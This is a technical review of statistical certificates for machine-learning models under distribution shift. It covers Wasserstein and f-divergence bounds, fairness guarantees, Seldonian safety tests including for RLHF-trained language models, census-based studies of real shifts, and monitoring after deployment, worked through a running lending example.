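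Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend the approach to continuous losses with kinks, including those of most neural networks. They prove that if the radius exceeds α/√N, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst case around P_N is at least the true average loss, for every model in the family at once. Their proof also gives a guarantee under shift, because it shows that, within a range of radii, the worst case around P_N at radius ρ is at least the worst case around P at radius ρ − α/√N. Setting ρ = r + α/√N therefore bounds the average loss under every Q within r of P.

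Their radius bounds the average transport cost, not its root. If the cost is squared distance, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/2), and its square root, which is the equivalent distance, shrinks like N^(−1/4).

The constants are also large. Le and Malick's α depends on a lower bound for λ, the penalty per unit of transport, and their theorem requires a minimum sample size that depends on a critical radius. At the critical radius, an adversary can move everyone to the point of greatest loss for some model in the family. Suppose the lender considers a single model, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the lower bound for λ and the critical radius both equal 1. At δ = 0.05, α is about 197 and the theorem applies only to samples of more than 700,000 people. The rate no longer depends on the number of features, but the lender still cannot use the formula with 5,000 people. Le and Malick acknowledge that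 the constants could be improved.

Both theorems exclude yes-or-no harms, because these jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. They also exclude an infinite cost for changing someone's group.

### A direct bound for one model

For a single fixed model, a developer can avoid these restrictions by centring the ball on P and estimating the dual formula. Let φ_λ(z) be 1 for someone the model harms. For anyone else, let it be 1 − λd(z) or zero, whichever is larger, where d(z) is the person's distance from the unsafe set. When q = 1, duality gives

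worst-case harm rate within r of P ≤ λr + E_P[φ_λ(z)]

for every λ ≥ 0. The last term is an ordinary average of numbers between 0 and 1. If the developers choose λ on separate data, they can bound this average with Hoeffding's inequality, as in the Seldonian test.

With 5,000 people and δ = 0.05, this adds 1.7 percentage points to the sample average, regardless of the number of features. As before, the distances must not overstate how far people are from harm.

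### What the fairness theorems prove

Ehyaei and colleagues base their finite-sample results for group fairness on Le and Malick's. They introduce their main theorem as a bound on the worst disparity under shift. With f for the score whose average is the fairness gap, and B_r for a ball of radius r, the theorem itself is

sup over B_r(P_N) of E_Q[f] ≥ E_P[f] for every model.

The right-hand side is the gap in P, not the worst gap among distributions near P, so the theorem covers sampling error but gives no guarantee for a population that has shifted.

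The proposition that follows it does involve shifted populations:

sup over B_r(P_N) of E_Q[f] ≤ sup over B_(r + α/√N)(P) of E_Q[f].

This limits how conservative the certificate can be. Ehyaei and colleagues conclude from it that a radius of r + α/√N makes the worst case in the sample an upper bound on the worst case in the population. That conclusion needs a different inequality:

sup over B_(r + α/√N)(P_N) of E_Q[f] ≥ sup over B_r(P) of E_Q[f].

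The proposition does not imply this, because a faulty program that always reported too small a gap would satisfy the proposition and still certify unfair models. Le and Malick's proof contains the needed inequality, so the proposed inflation is correct under their assumptions, but the fairness audit does not meet those assumptions.

The main obstacle is that changing a person's group or label has infinite cost, so every distribution in the ball has the same group and label proportions as the sample. If group 1 makes up 20% of P, a sample of 5,000 has only a 1.4% chance of containing exactly 1,000 of its members. Otherwise, P lies outside the ball at every radius. An appendix proposition states that the ball contains P with high probability under the same cost, which contradicts the paper's description of the ball. A bound on the value could still hold, since an adversary can often make up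 for wrong proportions by changing people's features, but it would need a separate proof.

The DRUNE algorithm also differs from the theorem because its score has to divide by the sample's group proportions rather than the true group probabilities p₀ and p₁.

The rate is also slower than α/√N suggests, because α depends on the radius. Since f jumps at the decision boundary, the proof replaces it with a continuous function that is never lower. The smoothed strip around the boundary has to narrow as the radius shrinks, which makes α grow like 1/r. The appendix therefore gives a rate of N^(−1/4), so halving the radius takes 16 times as much data. This rate seems to hold only for q = 1. Le and Malick's radius corresponds to r^q in Ehyaei and colleagues' notation. With q = 2, which Ehyaei and colleagues use in their experiments, the same argument gives N^(−1/6), so halving the radius takes 64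 times as much data.

A developer with a fixed model can instead get a guarantee under shift from the direct bound. The dual formula for the fairness gap contains one average for each group, and Hoeffding's inequality can bound each average on held-out data. The formula also contains p₀ and p₁, which can safely be replaced by lower confidence bounds because smaller values only raise the result. If the lender divides δ = 0.05 equally among these four bounds, the two Hoeffding terms are 2.3 and 4.7 percentage points, which together add 7 points to the certified demographic parity gap in one direction. Reducing that to 2 points would take a sample of about 60,000 people.

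### Reweighting without covering P

As explained earlier, no KL or chi-square ball around P_N contains a continuous P. The Hellinger distance and total variation between P_N and such a P both equal 1, their maximum, so any Hellinger or total variation ball around P_N that contains P contains every other population.

Statisticians get around this with empirical likelihood. They reweight the sample slightly in every possible way, and use the range of averages this produces as a confidence interval for the average in P. The chi-square formula shows why this works. At a radius of z²/N, where z is a quantile of the normal distribution, the worst case is

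sample mean + z · √(sample variance/N),

which is the usual approximate confidence bound. For the lender's 180 harms and z = 1.645, it is 4.0%.

In 2016, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong extended this argument to a broad class of f-divergences and to the optimal values of robust problems. The same year, Lam showed that radii calibrated in this way give guarantees as good as those of the central limit theorem, even though the ball does not contain P. These guarantees are approximate and become more accurate as N grows.

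Here the sampling radius is z²/N = 0.00054. The chi-square ball that allowed group 1 to grow to 40% of the population had a radius of 0.25, more than 400 times as large. A set calibrated by empirical likelihood therefore offers almost no protection against shift.

To cover both, developers can first bound the relevant statistics of P and then compute the worst case from those bounds. Kang and colleagues do this for their Hellinger certificates by replacing each subpopulation's mean loss with an upper confidence bound and letting the sizes vary within confidence intervals, as long as they add up to 1. For changes within the subpopulations, they also bound the variances. This gives an upper bound for every P consistent with the intervals.

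Small subpopulations loosen the certificate. Suppose the lender's test sample splits by group and label into subpopulations of 3,000, 1,000, 500 and 500 people, and the model harms 50 people in one of the smallest. Under sensitive shifting, the certificate needs bounds on four harm rates and four sizes. If the lender gives each an equal part of δ = 0.05, the exact binomial upper bound on that subpopulation's harm rate is 13.8%, while the observed rate is 10%. Adding groups loosens the bounds further, because the subpopulations get smaller and δ is split among more bounds.

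### The running example with 5,000 test points

These corrections are modest for the lender's overall harm rate. An exact binomial bound, which uses no normal approximation, puts the true rate at no more than 4.06% with 95% confidence. The worst case under KL or chi-square rises with the training rate, so the lender can substitute 4.06% into the earlier formulas. At a KL radius of 0.105, this gives a worst case of 15.8%.

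For demographic shift, the estimate at a 40% share is again 5.2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the approximate 95% bound is 5.9%.

| Set | Rates known exactly | Bound from 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Only group shares change, up to 40% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.25 | 12.9% | 13.9% |
| KL ball, radius 0.105 | 14.8% | 15.8% |

Sampling error adds a point or less in each row, while the choice of set makes a difference of almost 10 points. Collecting more test data would therefore do little to help the lender pass under a KL ball of this size. The correction for sampling error matters more near the 8% limit, where it lowers the largest KL radius at which the model passes by about a quarter, from 0.021 to 0.016.

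The KL adversary also magnifies sampling error. A 0.46-point increase in the training rate raised the worst case by one point, because the adversary gives each harmed person extra weight.

### Shifty without approximations

The 5.9% bound and Shifty's safety test both rely on the normal approximation, which can fail badly when harms are rare. If a model harms none of 20 held-out people, the weighted contributions have zero standard deviation and Shifty's bound is 0%. A model with a true harm rate of 13.9% would still produce such a sample 5% of the time.

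If the developers have to estimate the training shares, the weights also contain error, which the t-test doesn't account for because it treats the weights as known. In a sample of 5,000, an estimate of a 20% share can easily be off by a percentage point, so a weight that should be 2 could come out as 1.9 or 2.1.

For an overall harm rate, the lender can remove both problems by bounding the rate in each group separately. With half of δ for each group, the exact binomial bounds are 2.5% in group 0 and 12.0% in group 1. For a share π of group 1, the overall rate is then at most

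2.5% + π × 9.5%.

At a share of 40%, the exact guarantee gives a bound of 6.3%, which is 0.4 points higher than the approximate one. The bound is valid for every share at once, and the model passes for shares up to about 58%. With exact knowledge of the rates, it would pass for shares up to 75%.

Shifty also searches numerically for the worst proportions, and if the search stops too early, the bound is too low. An overall rate needs no search because its worst case has a simple solution. Fairness gaps are harder because the largest gap can fall inside the interval, as in the earlier example of city and rural applicants, where the gap peaked at 10 points in the middle.

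A safe alternative is to bound each group's approval rate separately over the whole interval. In that example, group 0's rate is highest at a city share of 20% and group 1's is lowest at 80%, which gives a valid but loose bound of 17 points. If the developers divide the interval into ten equal slices, repeat the calculation in each and keep the largest result, the bound falls to about 11 points. More slices bring it as close to 10 as they like. With real data, they would use confidence bounds on the approval rates and group proportions in the same calculation.

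### Choosing a model on the test data

The bounds in the running example assume that the test data did not influence the choice of model. Suppose the lender tries 20 unsafe models on the same 5,000 people, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The same problem arises when developers adjust a model after the algorithm returns NSF, then test it again on the same people.

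The Seldonian data split avoids this by testing a single candidate. To compare 20 models that it fixed in advance, the lender can instead test each at δ/20. For a model with 180 harms, the upper bound on the training rate then rises from 4.1% to 4.4%, and the KL worst case from 15.8% to 16.5%. The allowance grows slowly with the number of models. Under Hoeffding's inequality, it rises from 1.7 percentage points for one model to 4.1 for a million.

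Training a model to minimize its own certificate searches over infinitely many models, so the guarantee has to hold uniformly over all of them. Le and Malick's theorem provides such a guarantee, and its α includes a term for the richness of the model family. For typical parametric models, this term grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the sample size N must grow in proportion to the number of parameters to keep the term's contribution to α/√N constant. For a large neural network, certifying on a separate test set usually requires much less data.

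Choosing the radius after seeing the test results is less of a problem in the KL example, because the whole curve of worst cases follows from one statement, that the training rate is at most 4.06%. If that is true, the bounds at all radii are valid together, and the lender can use any of them. The same is true of the line for group 1's share. But if the lender tries defining the groups by sex, age and region in turn and reports the attribute with the lowest bound, it has to divide δ among all three.

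## Whether real shifts fall inside the sets

A certificate for the lender's model covers only the populations in its ambiguity set. If the applicant population at the new branches falls outside the set, testing on a larger sample will not make the certificate cover it. To study how often this happens, researchers have mostly used US census surveys, which record the same features and outcomes in every state and year.

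### Which part of the population changes

In 2023 Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much accuracy models lose when used in another place or year. They used three prediction tasks from census surveys, plus records of traffic accidents and taxi trips. They split each loss into a part caused by changes in the features and a part caused by changes in how the label depends on them. To do this, they compared both populations on a blend of their feature distributions that favours cases common in both. With the features matched, any remaining difference comes from how the label depends on them.

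Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of populations. In 87% of those pairs, the changed relation caused more than half of the loss (the paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%). These are six of the published examples:

| Task | Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Part due to the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
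| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main reason. Two applicants with the same recorded income and debts may face very different living costs in different states, so one repays and the other does not. Changed features dominated only in the last row, where the population shifted over time rather than between places.

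Demographic sets and sets that assume covariate shift exclude every shift in which the relation changes within groups. An f-divergence ball can include such shifts, but only if it is large enough. Suppose the California accident model was wrong in 20% of cases in California and 41.6% in Oregon. The two-number calculation then gives a KL divergence of at least 0.12 between the two populations. In the running example, a ball of that radius has a worst-case harm rate of almost 16%, twice the lender's limit. For the move to Puerto Rico, the same assumption gives a minimum divergence of only 0.03, but the true divergence could be much larger.

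The 169 pairs all involve sharp drops in accuracy, so they show which shifts do damage but give little indication of how common those shifts are. Liu and colleagues also tested milder shifts. In Adult and COMPAS, they trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. It did nearly as well as the best model for that smaller group, which suggests that the relation between features and label largely carries over. Much of the research on robust fairness uses these two data sets, so those experiments may not have included the most harmful kind of shift.

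In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the extended version of the paper, last revised in November 2024, Liu and colleagues again found that changes in the relation between features and labels were the most common kind of shift. Robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model class and its tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. These results concern accuracy after training, so a certificate can still be valid for a model that robust training failed to improve.

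*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extended the census work to 7,650 shifts between places. It warns that when the relation between features and outcome changes, the original data may reveal little about the new population. To bring in outside knowledge, it uses a language model to turn each record, along with information about the place, into extra features that can stand in for missing ones.

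### Fairness bounds on census data

Chen and colleagues, who gave each group its own budget, used their census records to check whether their bounds hold under real shifts. They trained linear classifiers to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with separate thresholds for men and women. They then applied each classifier either to another state in the same year or, within one state, to data from 2018 instead of 2014. They used their covariate-shift bounds between states, where mainly the features had shifted, and their label-shift bound over time, where mainly the label had shifted.

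For shifts over time, the label-shift bound on the demographic parity gap was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the bounds on equalized odds were also higher than the real gaps, and were tightest for accurate classifiers. The demographic parity bound between states was useful only for some thresholds. If the model accepts half of a group, and the weights that match one state's feature distribution to another's have a variance of 1, the bound allows that group's acceptance rate to change by up to 50 percentage points.

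These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the relation between features and label was the main problem between states, because the two teams measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked which variables had changed, while Liu and colleagues asked which changes reduced accuracy. A small change in the relation can reduce accuracy more than a large change in race or working hours. Demographic parity also ignores the true labels, so a change in the relation cannot violate a bound on it.

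The result over time is harder to interpret. Label shift requires the distribution of features among people above the income cutoff to be the same in both years, and likewise for people below it. Inflation alone could violate that, because people in lower-paid jobs start to cross a fixed cutoff of $50,000 as nominal wages rise. The bound still held, perhaps because it was loose.

Both bounds also require the size of the shift as an input. Chen and colleagues could measure it because they had data from both populations, but a lender would have to set this budget before opening its branches. The experiment therefore supports the form of the bounds but does not test how well anyone can choose the budget in advance.

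### From California to eleven other states

Taturyan and colleagues tested demographic shift more directly. They trained models to predict income on 80,000 Californian records from the 2018 survey, chose settings using three other states, and tested on 11 more. White residents made up 68% to 95% of the population in the test states.

If the states differed only in the mix of groups, each model would have the same parity gap in every state, and its overall rate of positive predictions would be linear in the White share, with a slope equal to that gap. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points except for accuracy. Every method except the unconstrained model had a tolerance of 1 point.

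| Method | Average parity gap | Slope across states | Largest distance from target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 75.1% |
| STABLE | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 76.4% |
| Training under fairness constraints | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 76.0% |
| Adjusting outputs after training | 4.0 | 21.7 | 6.9 | 75.3% |
| Shifty | 0.6 | 4.2 | 40.3 | 65.1% |

The first two columns differ for every method. For the model with adjusted outputs, the slope is more than five times the gap, so most of the variation between states must come from something other than the mix of groups. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the shift does not exactly follow their demographic model. One likely reason is that they use only two groups. Non-White people in California may have quite different jobs and incomes from those in another state, and the overall share does not show this.

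STABLE stayed closest to its target rate in every test state, so it was useful even though its assumption failed. Its constraint limited the parity gap to about 1 point in the Californian data, before sampling error, but the gap averaged 5.2 points in the test states, so a lender could not have relied on the 1-point limit in a typical state.

Shifty was the only method whose average gap stayed below 1 point. But its overall rate was as much as 40 points from the target, and its true positive rate in the equal opportunity test was as much as 60 points away. Those distances suggest that it gave almost everyone the same prediction, which keeps the gap small in any population.

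### What reweighting can repair

While several things change at once in census data, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) created shifts one at a time in *Available Guardrails*. They study selective prediction, in which a system acts only when its confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a person. Their certificate guarantees that, with high probability over the calibration data, the system is right in at least 90% of the cases it handles. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system handles.

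Priye and colleagues ran the shift experiments on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. Some of the requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the assistant's functions. The researchers trained five models and repeated each test 30 times per model.

One set of tests changed only the proportion of out-of-scope requests. When it reached 30%, precision under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data with the known proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. With estimated weights, coverage was 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the promised 90%.

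Coverage falls partly because there is less calibration data. Suppose 6.25% of calibration requests are out of scope, as in the study's main evaluation pool. To imitate a population in which 30% are out of scope, the developers can keep every out-of-scope request but only about one in six of the others, which leaves about a fifth of the data. The new population is also harder, so the system has to decline more requests.

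In the other tests, Priye and colleagues kept the requests the same but turned some confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting by features compares how common each request is before and after the shift. Here the requests are the same, so every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the data unchanged. Only new labels can reveal the errors. When 5% of the confident correct answers became wrong, recalibration with new labels restored precision to 91.3%, at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no run produced a certificate, which is unsurprising because even a previously perfect system could then reach only 90% precision.

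A broader ambiguity set could have included the 5% shift in advance. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 around the distribution of cases the system handles includes a population in which 5% of right answers become wrong. To guarantee 90% precision over that ball, the developers would have needed 95% precision before the shift, which would have reduced coverage even if no shift had occurred.

### Safety constraints on language models

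In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian test to the stage of training in which a language model learns from people's comparisons of its answers. They train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. The algorithm searches for the most helpful language model that meets a deliberately strict limit on average cost, then runs the Seldonian test on that average using held-out prompts.

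The guarantee covers only the population of prompts from which the developers sampled. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that harmful prompts may become more common or users may rephrase requests to evade detection. They leave both problems to future work.

Methods from earlier sections could handle the first problem. Suppose 2% of prompts are harmful requests, with an average cost of 5, and the rest have an average cost of −1. The overall average is −0.88, which meets a limit of zero. If the average costs within each category stay fixed, the model meets the limit until harmful requests exceed a sixth of all prompts, so developers could certify it for a range of shares below one sixth.

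Rephrasing is more difficult because it changes the cost within a category. Users who want a forbidden answer also rephrase their requests to find prompts on which a model fails, whereas loan applicants do not coordinate to produce the population that harms the most people. The worst case over an ambiguity set may therefore describe these users' behaviour realistically, provided that the set contains the prompts they find.

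The cost model is another weak point. It learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is more harmful, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. The limit of zero is therefore partly arbitrary, and a new mix of prompts could change the average cost even if the answers were no more harmful.

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with an allowed failure rate of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test and was safe on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the guarantee. But because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment did not check whether the safety test rejects unsafe candidates.

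Priye and colleagues also certified a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, that chooses which software tool to call. It could act on 79% of requests with a precision target of 80%, but on only 17% with a target of 90%. This certificate, too, applies only to the distribution that supplied the calibration data.

### Checking the assumption after deployment

Once the branches open, the lender can start comparing its assumption with real applicants. It can measure group shares and the demographic parity gap immediately, without waiting for outcomes. Harm rates and equal opportunity depend on outcomes, which the lender may never observe for applicants it rejects. To learn whether they would have repaid, it would have to approve some of them anyway.

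A small sample of outcomes can be enough to cast doubt on an assumption. The demographic certificate assumes that the harm rate in group 1 is still 10%. If so, the chance of finding 16 or more harmed people among 100 new members of the group is about 4%, so the lender can treat such a result as evidence against the assumption. If a recession has doubled the rate to 20%, the lender has an 87% chance of finding 16 or more.

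Finding fewer than 16 harmed people would not confirm the assumption, although one failed prediction is enough to reject it. If the true rate had risen to 12%, the check would miss the change about 86% of the time. The assumption also covers everything else about each group, such as its incomes, debts and repayment rates, and a sample of 100 people can test only a little of that.

If the old region had no farmers, a single farmer among the new applicants proves that the deployment population is outside a KL ball of any radius, because any positive share of farmers makes the divergence infinite. But a sample of 1,000 applicants with no farmers is still consistent with a share of up to 0.3%. No finite sample can confirm that a population lies inside the ball unless the lender adds an assumption about who could apply.

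The lender can instead try to confirm the constraint itself, which is easier because it concerns one number. If the harm rate at the new branches is 5.2%, roughly 500 outcomes give an 80% chance of certifying that it is below 8%. If the rate is 7.5%, the same chance requires about 18,000. Priye and colleagues also found that the required sample grows sharply as the true rate approaches the limit. For an 80% chance of certifying that one group's error rate was below 10%, they needed 179 examples when the true rate was 5%. With 50 groups, they needed 450 examples per group at a true rate of 5% and 13,407 per group at 9%.

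Nobody can say how the relation between income and repayment has changed for farmers if the old data contain no farmers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of a changed relation is undefined when the two populations do not overlap. It proposes a measure that remains well defined, and estimators with finite-sample error bounds. Once the lender has labelled data from both populations, such a measure could help it judge how far its assumption was from the truth.

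When labels are scarce, the lender can collect them where a change is most likely. Liu and colleagues trained a decision tree to find the people for whom models fitted to California and Puerto Rico disagreed most. These people were mainly college graduates in business and educational jobs. A sample from that group is more likely to expose a broken assumption than a random sample of the same size, but it cannot by itself give the overall harm rate.

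Monitoring can also be too slow. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints. Checking that often raises the risk of false alarms, so the monitor required strong evidence at each checkpoint. When 2.5% of confident correct answers became wrong, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, and the system kept acting on those answers in the meantime.
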